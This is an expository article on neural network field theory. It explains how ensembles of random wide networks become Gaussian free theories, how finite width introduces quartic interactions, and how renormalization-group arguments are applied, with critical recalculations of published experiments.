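# Neural network field theory and Wilsonian renormalization of network ensembles

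## How an ensemble of random wide networks becomes a free field theory

Neural network field theory treats a neural network with random weights as a random function and studies it with mathematics that physicists developed for fields. A field is a quantity that has a value at every point of a space, such as the temperature of the air in a room. A neural network likewise assigns a number to every point in the space of its possible inputs. If the network is very wide, its random output follows a Gaussian distribution, the same kind of distribution that describes particles that don't interact. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, proposed that narrower networks correspond to particles that do interact. They then used the renormalization group, a method for relating descriptions of one system at different scales, to work out which interactions matter.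 In 2021, Erbin, Lahoche and Samary reworked the renormalization step without assuming that the interactions are weak.

Random networks also matter in practice because training nearly always starts from one. Knowing how they behave helps engineers choose the spread of the initial weights and the training step size, as Hanin (2022) points out in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*.

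### From random weights to a random function

The simplest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₁ σ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁

The input x is a list of d_in numbers. The matrix W₀ and the biases b₀ turn it into N numbers, one for each neuron in the hidden layer, and N is the width of the network. A fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, acts on each of these numbers separately. The weights W₁ then combine the N results into a single output, and b₁ shifts it. Before training, a program fills all of these with independent Gaussian random numbers of mean zero. The entries of W₀ have variance σ_W²/d_in, those of W₁ have variance σ_W²/N, and the biases have variance σ_b². (The symbols σ_W and σ_b are standard deviations and have nothing to do with the activation function.)

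Each setting of the weights gives one function f, and drawing new weights gives a different function. A probability distribution over weights therefore defines a probability distribution over functions. Networks with the same architecture and weights drawn from the same distribution form a network ensemble. Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Field Theories*, call the two distributions the parameter-space and function-space descriptions of the same object. Sampling in parameter space only takes a random number generator, but the probability of a given function is usually unknown. A physicist normally starts from the function-space description, with a formula for the probability of every field but no easy way to sample one.

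At infinite width both descriptions are available because of the central limit theorem. Let h_j(x) be the output of neuron j. The network's output f(x) is b₁ plus a sum of N terms, each a weight from W₁ times one h_j(x). The terms are independent and identically distributed, with variance proportional to 1/N, so their sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs together, so the values of f at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process.

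Demirtas and colleagues give a short proof that also shows how fast the network approaches the limit. It uses cumulants, which are numbers that describe a random variable's distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and for a Gaussian all the later ones are zero. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its r-th cumulant by c^r. So when N independent copies of a variable are summed and divided by √N, the r-th cumulant of the result is the original one divided by N^(r/2−1). As N grows, the variance stays the same and every higher cumulant goes to zero. The proof requires independent terms with finite variance, and field theorists who want interactions at infinite width get them by making the weights depend on one another.

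Radford Neal found the Gaussian limit for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, extended it to essentially all modern feedforward and recurrent architectures, including those with convolution, attention and normalization layers. N, the quantity that has to grow, is the number of channels in a convolutional network and the number of attention heads in a transformer (Halverson, 2025, *Field Theory and Neural Networks*). Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, added a rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance for a similarly broad class. This distance is roughly how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

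### The action and the dictionary

A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one ingredient, its kernel, which is the average product of the outputs at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)] = σ_b² + σ_W² E[h(x) h(x′)]

Here h is the output of any one neuron. For these networks, the kernel is the same at every width N, because the sum has N terms and each has a factor of 1/N. Narrow and wide networks therefore differ only in averages of products of more than two outputs.

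The probability of a whole function f is then proportional to e^(−S[f]), with

S[f] = ½ ∫ dx ∫ dx′ f(x) Ξ(x, x′) f(x′)

where Ξ is the inverse of the kernel, in the sense that ∫ dx′ K(x, x′) Ξ(x′, x″) = δ(x − x″). This is the ordinary formula for a multivariate Gaussian, with its inverse covariance matrix, carried over to infinitely many points. Physicists call S the action. It is minus the logarithm of the probability, up to a constant, and a theory whose action is purely quadratic in the field is a free theory. Halverson and colleagues set out the correspondence as a dictionary:

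| Network ensemble at infinite width | Free field theory |
|---|---|
| input x | point in space |
| output f(x) | field |
| kernel K(x, x′) | propagator |
| minus log-probability | action |

The propagator describes how a particle travels from one point to another. In the textbook free theory of a particle of mass m, Ξ is the differential operator −∇² + m², so the action is local, meaning that it relates the field at each point only to its immediate surroundings. Harvey (2026) stresses in *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer* that the inverse of a network's kernel is generally not a differential operator. The double integral then couples outputs at distant inputs, which is one of the larger departures from ordinary physics.

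Free theories are easy to work with because the kernel fixes everything else. The average product of the outputs at n inputs is the n-point function, and Wick's rule gives it for any Gaussian process: list all the ways to sort the n inputs into pairs, write a kernel for each pair, multiply within each list and add up the results. Four inputs allow three pairings:

G⁽⁴⁾(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = K(x₁, x₂)K(x₃, x₄) + K(x₁, x₃)K(x₂, x₄) + K(x₁, x₄)K(x₂, x₃)

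Each term in the four-point function can be drawn as two separate lines, which represent two particles that travel without meeting. These are the simplest Feynman diagrams. Six inputs can be paired in fifteen ways. An odd number of inputs always leaves one unpaired, so the correlation functions of an odd number of inputs are zero.

### Three test networks, and the word "quantum"

Halverson and colleagues ran their experiments on three networks that differ only in the activation function. ReLU-net uses max(0, z), which is common in practice, and Erf-net uses the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. They designed the third, Gauss-net, to have a kernel that depends only on the difference between the two inputs. Its neurons compute an exponential and divide it by a normalizing factor:

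h(x) = exp(W₀x + b₀) / exp(σ_b² + σ_W²|x|²/d_in)

The average of a product of two such exponentials is a standard Gaussian integral. The normalizing factors cancel everything in it except the distance between the inputs, which leaves

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_W² exp(−σ_W²|x − x′|²/2d_in)

This kernel is a constant plus a bell curve. It does not change when both inputs shift by the same amount, whereas the kernels of ReLU-net and Erf-net depend on where the inputs lie. For example, with zero biases and positive one-dimensional inputs x and x′, ReLU-net's kernel is σ_W⁴xx′/2, which grows without limit as the inputs grow.

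None of this involves quantum mechanics. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) use the phrase "quantum field theory" for networks but remark that "statistical field theory" would be more accurate. The inputs lie in Euclidean space, with no time direction. Some statistical theories become quantum ones when one coordinate becomes time, but they must satisfy a condition called reflection positivity, without which the quantum theory would contain negative probabilities. Harvey proved that a large class of ensembles fails this condition. Suppose the inputs have two or more dimensions, the output has finite variance at each point, and the kernel is continuous and unchanged by rotations, reflections and shifts. Reflection positivity makes such a kernel convex along a line, and rotation symmetry makes it start out flat. A bounded convex function that starts out flat is constant,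 so any kernel that varies fails the condition.

Gauss-net's kernel meets all of those conditions and varies, so it has no quantum counterpart in two or more dimensions. It has none in one dimension either, because there the kernel of a quantum theory must be a mixture of decaying exponentials, a standard result that Ferko and Mutchler (2026) build on in *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*. Such mixtures are convex on either side of zero, unlike Gauss-net's bell-curve kernel. Ferko and Mutchler also find that networks of finite width generically break at least one of the usual requirements on a quantum field theory. Network theorists can still use the physicists' technique for calculating with almost-Gaussian random functions, which works whether or not the averages correspond to a quantum theory.

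### What is left over at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so Wick's rule fails by a small amount. The connected n-point function is a natural measure of this failure. It is the part of the n-point function that products of lower ones do not account for. For example, the connected four-point function is the full four-point function minus the three pairings.

We can find its size by counting the nonzero terms. The output bias is Gaussian and independent of everything else, so only the weighted sum over neurons contributes. Averaging the product of four copies of that sum, one for each input, gives a sum over four neuron indices. The weights in W₁ are independent with mean zero, so a term is nonzero only if every neuron in it appears an even number of times.

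One possibility is that all four indices name the same neuron. There are N such terms, and each contains the average fourth power of a weight, which is 3σ_W⁴/N². Together they are of order 1/N. Otherwise the indices name two different neurons, twice each. For each of the three pairings there are N(N−1) such terms, each with a factor σ_W⁴/N², so they add up to the Wick prediction times (1 − 1/N). Subtract the Wick prediction and only pieces of order 1/N are left:

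G⁽⁴⁾ connected = (σ_W⁴/N) (3E₁₂₃₄ − E₁₂E₃₄ − E₁₃E₂₄ − E₁₄E₂₃)

where E₁₂ is short for the average of h(x₁)h(x₂), and so on. If all four inputs are equal, the bracket is three times the variance of h², which cannot be negative. Narrow networks thus produce extreme outputs more often than a Gaussian would. For Gauss-net with σ_W = σ_b = 1 and inputs near zero, the formula gives about 161/N, against a Gaussian prediction of 12. The correction is more than six times the prediction at width 2, and a little over 1% of it at width 1000.

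By the same counting, only terms in which all six indices coincide contribute to the connected six-point function. There are N such terms, each with a weight factor of order 1/N³, so the connected function is of order 1/N². The full six-point function still differs from its Wick prediction by order 1/N, because it also contains the connected four-point function multiplied by a kernel.

Halverson and colleagues worked out these two cases and conjectured that the connected 2k-point function scales as 1/N^(k−1). With one hidden layer, this is the cumulant rule with r = 2k. Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the neurons in the last hidden layer all depend on the same random layers below, so they are no longer independent. Hanin proved a bound of the same order for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. In the deep networks that Hanin solved explicitly, the non-Gaussian effects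 grow with the ratio of depth to width, so a wide network that is also very deep can be far from Gaussian.

In 2020, Halverson and colleagues measured the scaling at ten widths from 2 to 1000, using one-dimensional inputs. For each architecture and width, they ran 100 batches of 100,000 random networks. They averaged the products of outputs at six fixed inputs and used the scatter between batches as the noise level. The two-point deviations stayed below the noise at every width, as expected if the kernel is exact. The four-point and six-point deviations fell with a slope of about −1 on log-log axes until they dropped below the noise. The connected six-point function fell with a slope of about −2 for Gauss-net and ReLU-net. For Erf-net it was below the noise at every width, so its scaling could not be tested.

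These powers of N are exact for a single hidden layer, so the agreement mainly confirms that the sampling was good enough to detect the effect. The experiment also provides little information about how the deviations depend on the inputs, because Gauss-net's six inputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where its kernel is constant to within about one part in ten thousand.

### Renormalization in physics

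Wilsonian renormalization, the other half of the subject, comes from the physics of matter near a critical point. At its critical temperature and pressure, water contains drops and bubbles of every size from atomic to visible. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) explains that such systems have far too many interacting variables to average over at once. He averages over them in stages, starting with fluctuations on the scale of atoms and moving to longer ones.

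Leo Kadanoff had already sketched a version of this for magnets. He grouped neighbouring atomic magnets into blocks, replaced each block by its average, and assumed that the blocks influence each other by the same kind of law as the atoms, with different strengths. Wilson did the same with waves. Split the field into a slowly varying part f_L and a rapidly varying part f_H, and average over the rapid part alone:

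e^(−S′[f_L]) = ∫ Df_H e^(−S[f_L + f_H])

The new action S′ contains only the slow part, yet it gives the same predictions for everything that varies slowly, because the step carries out part of an average that the full calculation would need anyway. Phillips (2023), in *Fifty years of Wilsonian renormalization and counting*, explains that it helps to remove a very thin slice of wavelengths at a time because each step then changes the action only slightly, and the sequence of steps becomes a smooth flow of the action's coefficients, the couplings. A coupling's beta function is the rate at which it changes with the logarithm of the scale. Physicists call the short-wavelength end of the flow the ultraviolet and the long-wavelength end the infrared.

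Couplings that grow in importance as the flow runs toward the infrared are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. Usually only a few are relevant, so systems that differ in every atomic detail can have the same large-scale behaviour. This is why all simple fluids share the same characteristics at their critical points.

Wilson illustrates the method with a magnet whose magnetization is M(x). Once he has averaged out all fluctuations shorter than about a length L, the free energy, which plays the part of the action, is

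F_L = ∫ dx [(∇M)² + R_L M² + U_L M⁴]

and the couplings R and U both depend on L. Near the critical temperature the distance over which atomic magnets line up grows as a power of the remaining temperature difference. The older theory of Lev Landau, which ignores the dependence on L, gives an exponent of 1/2. Even a rough calculation of the flow gives 0.6, and the observed value is about 2/3. The first two terms of the formula are quadratic, so without the third this would be a free theory like that of an infinitely wide network. The M⁴ term makes it an interacting one, and Halverson and colleagues added a term of the same form to the action of a network of finite width.

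## Finite width as an interaction between fields

For a network of finite width N, Halverson and colleagues used an action with two terms beyond the quadratic one:

S = S_Gaussian + ∫ dx [λ f(x)⁴ + κ f(x)⁶]

The coefficients λ and κ are couplings. In particle language, the f⁴ term lets four particle paths meet at a point, so particles can scatter off each other. This is an effective field theory, which keeps only the terms needed for a chosen accuracy and takes their coefficients from measurement.

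### Which terms the action needs

Odd powers of f drop out because the output weights and bias are distributed symmetrically about zero. This makes f and −f equally probable, and a term in f³ or f⁵ would make their probabilities differ.

For wide networks, the f⁶ term is negligible, and only λ is left at leading order in 1/N. The connected four-point function is of order 1/N and the connected six-point function is of order 1/N², so Halverson and colleagues infer that λ scales as 1/N and κ as 1/N².

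The output bias also does not contribute to the interaction, because it is independent and Gaussian. In the λ and κ terms, f therefore stands for the output without its bias, and the corresponding kernel is K_W = K − σ_b².

To find the effect of λ on the four-point function, expand e^(−S) to first order. The new term is −λ ∫ dy times the Gaussian average of f(x₁)f(x₂)f(x₃)f(x₄)f(y)⁴. Wick's rule pairs these eight factors in 105 ways:

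- In 24 of them, each of the four inputs is paired with a factor at y, so four lines meet there.
- In 72, two inputs are paired with each other and the other two with factors at y, whose two leftover factors form a loop.
- In 9, the factors at y are paired only among themselves. These cancel when the probabilities are normalized.

The 72 loop pairings only correct the two-point function. In a textbook theory they matter, because the kernel on each line is that of the free theory and interactions change it. Here the kernel K is already the exact two-point function at every width, so including the loops would count them twice. It also follows that S_Gaussian is not quite the action of the infinitely wide network. It is the quadratic action that gives K once the loops have been added. Halverson and colleagues avoid computing it by using K for every line and discarding the loops, which leaves

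G⁽⁴⁾ = (the three Wick pairings) − 24λ ∫ dy K_W(x₁,y) K_W(x₂,y) K_W(x₃,y) K_W(x₄,y)

### Calculating λ for Gauss-net

For Gauss-net we can work out λ by hand. With σ_b = σ_W = 1, one-dimensional inputs, and all four inputs near zero, the connected four-point function is 3(e⁴ − 1)/N, which is the 161/N given earlier.

Without its bias term, the kernel is K_W(0,y) = exp(−y²/2). The integral of its fourth power is √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, so the correction is −30.1λ. Setting this equal to 161/N gives λ ≈ −5.3/N, or −0.0053 at N = 1000. Halverson and colleagues, who use the opposite sign convention, fitted a value of 0.0046. The magnitudes differ by one to two standard errors for a sample of ten million networks.

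The probability of a function f is proportional to e^(−S), which grows without limit for large f because λ is negative. The quartic action therefore doesn't define a probability distribution and is only useful as an expansion for small corrections.

The real ensemble is well behaved. For any fixed hidden layer, the output is Gaussian with a variance that depends on that layer. Averaging over hidden layers mixes narrow and wide Gaussians, which makes large outputs more likely than they would be under a single Gaussian. In the single-variable case, Demirtas and colleagues show that a positive fourth cumulant always gives a negative quartic coefficient at this order. Their example, a sum of uniform random numbers, has a negative fourth cumulant and so a positive coefficient.

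### Predicting the six-point function

Halverson and colleagues measured λ by solving the four-point formula at each combination of four inputs. The values hardly varied, so they used the average to predict the six-point function. They did this for Gauss-net at width 1000, ReLU-net at width 20 and Erf-net at width 5. In all three cases the Gaussian prediction was too small, and adding the λ term brought it closer to the measurement. They describe the match for Gauss-net as excellent.

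This is a weaker test of the action than it seems. The six-point function of any ensemble symmetric under f → −f has three parts: the fifteen Wick pairings, fifteen products of a connected four-point function and a kernel, and the connected six-point function. The λ term is the second part, computed from the measured four-point function. Its success shows that the connected six-point function is fairly small, which would be true whatever action produced the four-point function.

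The exact sizes follow from the definitions of the networks:

| Network | Wick pairings | λ term | Connected six-point function (omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net, N = 1000, inputs near 0 | 120 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| ReLU-net, N = 20, all inputs equal to 1 | 1.88 | 1.41 | 0.21 |

For Gauss-net, λ accounts for only two thirds of the six-point function's deviation from the Gaussian prediction. The remaining third is easy to overlook on a plot of the whole function because it is 2% of the total. It is also hard to measure, because about half of it comes from neurons whose hidden bias is more than six standard deviations above zero, and a sample of ten million networks contains only about ten such neurons.

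### Fitting the coupling

In a second experiment, Halverson and colleagues asked whether λ is really a constant. They fitted three versions of the quartic term to the four-point function: a constant coupling λ₀, a coupling λ₀ + λ₂x² that varies with the input, and a third version that adds a non-local term, λ_NL ∫∫ dx dy f(x)² f(y)². They then tested each fit on a second set of inputs, which were √2 times the first. The average errors on the test inputs, as a percentage of the deviation from the Gaussian value, were tiny:

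| Network | Constant | With x² term | With x² and non-local terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net | 0.0145% | 0.0144% | 0.0156% |
| ReLU-net | 0.0035% | 0.0013% | 0.0012% |
| Erf-net | 0.030% | 0.0042% | 0.037% |

They concluded that a single number describes these networks very well, and that the non-local term captures some of ReLU-net's behaviour.

The errors are smaller than the sampling noise. Two independent samples of ten million networks would typically give deviations that differ by about 10% for Gauss-net and 1% for ReLU-net. This suggests that both sets of inputs went through the same random networks, in which case the test gives little evidence of how well the fit carries over to new networks.

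The task was also easy because Gauss-net's inputs again lay within 0.01 of zero, where its connected four-point function varies by less than 0.1%. Such data can determine only one combination of the couplings. Near zero, the x² term adds a quarter of λ₂ to the constant term, and the non-local term adds about 2.5 times λ_NL. The three fits give nearly the same total. The constant fit gave 0.0046. The second gave 0.0043 for the constant term and 0.0011 for λ₂, which combine to 0.0046, and the third combines to about 0.0044.

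For ReLU-net, a constant λ was guaranteed. With zero bias and positive one-dimensional inputs, the activation function satisfies max(0, wx) = x max(0, w), so f(x) = x f(1). Every network in the ensemble is therefore a straight line through the origin, and the connected four-point function is a constant times x₁x₂x₃x₄. The kernel is also proportional to x, so all three versions of the quartic term give this same form, and data of this kind cannot be used to distinguish them. When the x² term was added, the fitted λ₀ fell from 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the x² term replaced its entire contribution. The small improvements in the table therefore reflect the precision of the fitting procedure, not any property of the network captured by the non-local term.

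Halverson and colleagues did say that they chose inputs where a local correction works well, and that the correction might work only in part of the input space. The calculations above show that they tested only a small part of that space.

### When is the coupling a constant?

Halverson and colleagues conjectured that couplings are constant, or nearly so, if the kernel of the infinitely wide network is translation invariant, meaning that it doesn't change when all inputs shift by the same amount. They relied on Gerard 't Hooft's principle of technical naturalness, under which a coupling can reasonably be small if setting it to zero would restore a symmetry. The coupling λ(x) can be written as a constant plus a varying part. If the kernel is translation invariant, removing the varying part makes the whole action translation invariant, so the varying part should be small. They present this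 as a guiding principle that they cannot prove in general.

Gauss-net was designed to have a translation-invariant kernel, and its measured coupling was nearly constant. The couplings of ReLU-net and Erf-net were also nearly constant, although their kernels are not translation invariant, so the experiments could not separate the cases that the conjecture distinguishes.

An exact calculation does better. From the definition of Gauss-net, the average product of one neuron's output at four inputs is

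E[h(x₁)h(x₂)h(x₃)h(x₄)] = exp{4σ_b² + (σ_W²/d_in)(½|Σxᵢ|² − Σ|xᵢ|²)}

Gauss-net's connected four-point function changes when all the inputs shift together, because the normalizing factor removes the dependence on position from products of two outputs but not from products of four. With the settings used above, moving all four inputs from 0 to 1 multiplies the function by about 56. A constant λ would leave it unchanged, so the conjecture fails for Gauss-net, the network designed to illustrate it.

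Letting λ vary with position doesn't fix the local action either. For any function λ(y), the first-order correction is exp(−½Σxᵢ²) times a function of the sum of the inputs. The exact answer doesn't have this form, because it contains exp(−Σxᵢ²) and terms that depend on the distances between pairs of inputs, so Gauss-net requires an interaction that links separate points.

Demirtas and colleagues later published formulas that contain both facts, but did not apply the formulas to the 2020 experiments. Their four-point function for Gauss-net depends on sums of inputs as well as differences. It omits the factor e^(4σ_b²), without which the connected function would vanish at zero. They also point out that ReLU-net's two-point function splits into factors that each depend on only one input.

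### Deriving the action from the network

The 2020 paper guessed the form of the action and fitted its coefficients. Demirtas and colleagues derive the action from the connected functions, which are known exactly for many networks. They use the Edgeworth expansion, a statistical method for reconstructing a probability distribution from its cumulants. Ordinary Feynman diagrams start from couplings and give connected functions. In their version the two swap roles, so the connected functions sit where lines meet and each line stands for an inverse kernel Ξ. At leading order in 1/N, the quartic coupling is

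g(x₁,…,x₄) = −(1/24) ∫ dy₁…dy₄ G⁽⁴⁾(y₁,…,y₄) connected × Ξ(y₁,x₁) Ξ(y₂,x₂) Ξ(y₃,x₃) Ξ(y₄,x₄)

and the interaction term is the integral of g f(x₁)f(x₂)f(x₃)f(x₄) over all four points. The single number λ has become a function of four positions.

Their clearest example is Cos-net, which has a cosine activation function and hidden biases drawn uniformly from a full period. All of its n-point functions are unchanged by shifts and rotations, so it has all the symmetry the conjecture requires, but its quartic interaction is still non-local. Symmetry makes g depend only on the differences between positions, but it doesn't force the four positions to coincide.

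A cosine neuron is a wave that extends over the whole input space, so its outputs at distant inputs depend on the same few random weights. With two inputs at 0 and two at a distance L, Cos-net's connected four-point function tends to σ_W⁴/(2N) as L grows, where σ_W²/N is the variance of the output weights. In ordinary field theories it would go to zero, a property called cluster decomposition.

Demirtas and colleagues also study the interactions that dependent weights produce at infinite width. Their simplest example is a sum of N products aᵢhᵢ, divided by √N. With probability 1 − α the hᵢ are independent, and with probability α they are all pulled towards a shared random number. The fourth cumulant tends to a constant times 9α − 3α² as N grows, so the sum stays non-Gaussian. However, the higher cumulants are generally all of order α too, so the action has infinitely many terms of similar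 importance and there is no longer a reason to stop at f⁴.

The same idea can be used in reverse to build a network for a chosen action. Demirtas and colleagues start with an infinitely wide cosine network whose kernel is that of the free particle of mass m. They then multiply the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−(λ/24) ∫ dx f(x)⁴), with f written in terms of the weights. The result is φ⁴ theory, the standard first example of a local interacting theory. But the network's weights are no longer independent, and Demirtas and colleagues say it is unclear whether they can be sampled easily. Easy sampling was the main attraction of describing a field by a network.

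### Which theories can networks realise?

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a field theory as a probability distribution over fields, which may be too rough to have a value at each point, and a network description as a rule that turns random parameters into such fields. *Universality of Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) proves that every field theory defined by a non-negative probability measure has such a description with countably infinitely many parameters. "Network" here means any function with random parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a familiar architecture or a practical way to sample the fields.

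A network can have finitely many parameters without being finite in a practical sense. *Universality of Neural Network Field Theory* also shows that a single random number between 0 and 1 is enough in principle. Ferko and Mutchler explain that the number's infinitely many digits can encode the whole field, but reading them takes infinitely many operations. They therefore study networks that are finite in practice, such as a sum over N neurons.

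One proof concerns quantum mechanics, where the field depends only on time. If the network is a sum of N fixed functions with random coefficients, its covariance has at most N independent components. The covariance of a nontrivial quantum system has infinitely many on any interval of time, so the two cannot match exactly. There is a further obstacle in two or more dimensions, because the fields of a typical quantum theory are too rough to have finite variance at a point, whereas a finite sum of ordinary neurons usually has finite variance.

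Ferko and Mutchler note that reducing an infinite network for a free theory to N neurons often introduces non-local interactions of order 1/N, as in Cos-net. They know of no general proof that every finite network must be non-local.

An effective field theory doesn't need to be exact, so physicists accept failures of reflection positivity that occur only at scales outside the theory's range of validity. Harvey argues that this reasoning doesn't apply to finite-width ensembles with finite variance at each point, because nothing in their construction separates the scales where reflection positivity fails from the scales that the theory is supposed to describe. The remaining options are to give up finite variance at a point or exact rotation invariance.

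## Two renormalization group flows for the same networks

To find the quartic coupling λ, Halverson and colleagues divide a network's connected four-point function by an integral over all inputs y. For ReLU-net this integral is infinite because the kernel grows with y, so they cut it off at ±Λ. Their renormalization group flow describes how λ changes with Λ. In *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (2022), Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary argue that this is not renormalization in the usual sense. They derive two versions of their own flow, one that coarsens the data and one that changes the spread of the weights.

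### Limiting the range of inputs

Without biases, ReLU-net's kernel K_W(x, y) doubles when y doubles. The product of four kernels therefore grows as |y|⁴, and integrating over d_in dimensions adds another d_in powers:

∫ dy K_W(x₁,y) K_W(x₂,y) K_W(x₃,y) K_W(x₄,y) = C Λ^(d_in+4)

Here y runs from −Λ to Λ in each dimension, and C depends on the four inputs but not on Λ. The network's actual four-point function cannot depend on where a theorist stops an integral, so Halverson and colleagues require dG⁽⁴⁾/dΛ = 0. The λ term in G⁽⁴⁾ is −24λCΛ^(d_in+4), and it stays fixed only if

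β(λ) = dλ/d log Λ = −(d_in + 4) λ

In one dimension, with σ_W = 1 and positive inputs, the coupling works out to λ = −12.5/(NΛ⁵). This explains why the fitted value for ReLU-net was so small: at width 20 and Λ = 100, the formula gives the same magnitude, 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹. With Λ = 10, the same networks would have a coupling 100,000 times larger.

Halverson and colleagues motivate the cutoff with images of handwritten digits, where each input is the brightness of a pixel. A limit at extreme black and extreme white should make no difference to predictions about grey images. For ReLU-net, however, most of the integral comes from the largest inputs. In one dimension, inputs between Λ/2 and Λ contribute 97% of it. Predictions near zero are insensitive to Λ only because λ is refitted whenever Λ changes.

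To test the beta function, they measured the four-point functions of ReLU-nets with one, two and three input dimensions, calculated λ for a range of cutoffs, and plotted log λ against log Λ. The slopes agreed very well with the expected −5, −6 and −7.

This test could hardly have failed, because the four-point function does not depend on Λ. The same measured values are used for every cutoff, and only the integral in the denominator changes. That integral is exactly proportional to Λ^(d_in+4) when the biases are zero. Replacing the measured four-point function with random numbers would have produced lines with the same slopes at different heights. The agreement confirms that the numerical integration worked, but it is not evidence about the networks.

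### Why keep an irrelevant coupling?

Because λ shrinks as Λ grows, it is irrelevant in that direction of the flow. Halverson and colleagues keep it anyway, since dropping it would bring back the Gaussian process and leave the finite-width effects unexplained. Their rule is to keep the leading term that can produce the phenomenon. They compare this to the scattering of sunlight by neutral atoms in the air, where the leading interaction is also irrelevant but explains why blue light scatters more than red.

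For ReLU-net, the effect of λ does not even shrink. The coupling multiplies an integral that grows exactly as fast as λ falls.

The same cancellation weakens one of their arguments for ignoring the sextic coupling κ. They conclude that κ becomes negligible at a large cutoff because it falls as Λ^−(d_in+6), faster than λ. But the integrals that multiply κ grow as Λ^(d_in+6), so its contribution to the correlation functions also stays constant. κ is negligible in wide networks because of its extra factor of 1/N.

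Gauss-net needs no cutoff. Its kernel falls off so quickly that the integral converges, and λ stops changing once Λ is more than a few times the kernel's width. Halverson and colleagues conclude that this network does not need renormalization. Erbin and colleagues disagree, because renormalization in physics both removes infinities and relates the microscopic theory's couplings to those measured in experiments, which differ even when every integral is finite.

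### The objection about infrared and ultraviolet

Wilson's cutoff limits how fine the details of a field can be, and lowering it averages over the finest ones. Halverson and colleagues' cutoff limits the size of the input region, so Erbin and colleagues classify it as an infrared cutoff. Changing it does not average over any part of the field. Physicists vary the volume of a system when they study phase transitions, to estimate its behaviour at infinite volume, but they do not count this as a renormalization group flow.

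Erbin and colleagues put the ultraviolet end at the resolution of the data. A computer stores each input to a limited number of decimals, so the inputs effectively lie on a grid with some spacing a₀. They acknowledge that placing the ultraviolet end there is a choice. If the data are already frequencies, for instance, the roles of fine and coarse could be reversed.

For networks, the exact two-point function, which includes the effects of all fluctuations, is available from the start, but the microscopic action is unknown. This reverses the usual problem in physics, where one starts with a microscopic action and calculates what happens at large scales. Since averaging discards information, many microscopic actions lead to the same correlation functions. Erbin and colleagues therefore look for a class of actions that match the measurements to within experimental precision.

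### An equation for strong interactions

Their main tool is the Wetterich–Morris equation, which describes Wilson's averaging without assuming that the couplings are small. It uses the effective action Γ, whose diagrams without loops give the exact correlation functions.

The method starts by adding a term ½ ∫ dp f(−p) r_k(p²) f(p) to the microscopic action S, where p is the frequency of a wave in input space. The function r_k, called the regulator, is large for frequencies well below k and close to zero above k. It holds slow waves still and lets fast ones fluctuate. Averaging over the fast waves gives an effective action Γ_k. At the highest frequency that the grid allows, nothing has fluctuated yet and Γ_k equals S. At k = 0, everything has, and Γ_k equals Γ. In between,

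dΓ_k/dk = ½ ∫ dp/(2π)^(d_in) (dr_k/dk) [Γ_k⁽²⁾ + r_k]⁻¹(p, −p)

where Γ_k⁽²⁾ is the second derivative of Γ_k with respect to the field. The factor in square brackets, once inverted, is the propagator at that stage of the averaging. In words, the rate at which the effective action changes is half the propagator, weighted by how fast the regulator is changing and summed over all frequencies.

The equation is exact, but solving it requires approximations because the flow of the two-point part depends on the four-point part, which depends on the six-point part, and so on. Erbin and colleagues keep the parts up to the six-point part and drop the rest. This approximation allows for strong interactions, as long as the omitted terms do not matter.

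### The passive flow: coarser data

In the passive flow the networks stay the same and the grid gets coarser. Erbin and colleagues mostly use the local potential approximation, which replaces the inverse kernel by p² + m² and allows only interactions at a single point, (u₄/4!) f⁴ and (u₆/6!) f⁶. Measured in units of k, the mass and couplings are ū₂ = m²/k², ū₄ = k^(d_in−4) u₄ and ū₆ = k^(2d_in−6) u₆. Their derivatives with respect to log k include

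β₂ = −2ū₂ − c ū₄/(1+ū₂)²

β₄ = −(4 − d_in) ū₄ − c ū₆/(1+ū₂)² + 6c ū₄²/(1+ū₂)³

with a positive constant c that depends on d_in. When the couplings are small, the first term of β₄ dominates and ū₄ varies as k^(d_in−4). As k falls towards the infrared, the quartic coupling grows if the input has fewer than four dimensions and shrinks if it has more. It is thus relevant below four dimensions and irrelevant above. For the sextic coupling, the boundary is at three. These are the familiar results for particles, with d_in in place of the dimension of space.

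Taken at face value, this means that almost any coarsening would leave a free theory when inputs have hundreds of dimensions, even for narrow networks. For example, an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so halving the resolution would divide ū₄ by 2⁷⁸⁰.

The calculation assumes that the interaction is local and that the data have rotation symmetry, which makes the components of an input interchangeable. Gauss-net's interaction is not local, because it links separate points. Rotation symmetry makes little sense if one component is a person's age and another is their income.

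Erbin and colleagues suggest tensor field theories for such data but do not apply them to a network. In these theories, each component of an input can only be matched with the same component of another input. The theories have their own rules for how couplings scale, which do not rely on distances between points.

It is also unclear which dimension to count. Halverson and colleagues point out that the neurons in a deep layer can be treated as functions either of the original d_in inputs or of the M outputs of the layer before, and these two descriptions seem to have different dimensions. Halverson and colleagues suspect that the smaller dimension matters, because d_in inputs can reach only a d_in-dimensional part of the M-dimensional space. By the same reasoning, if real images fill only a low-dimensional part of pixel space, the relevant dimension could be far below 784.

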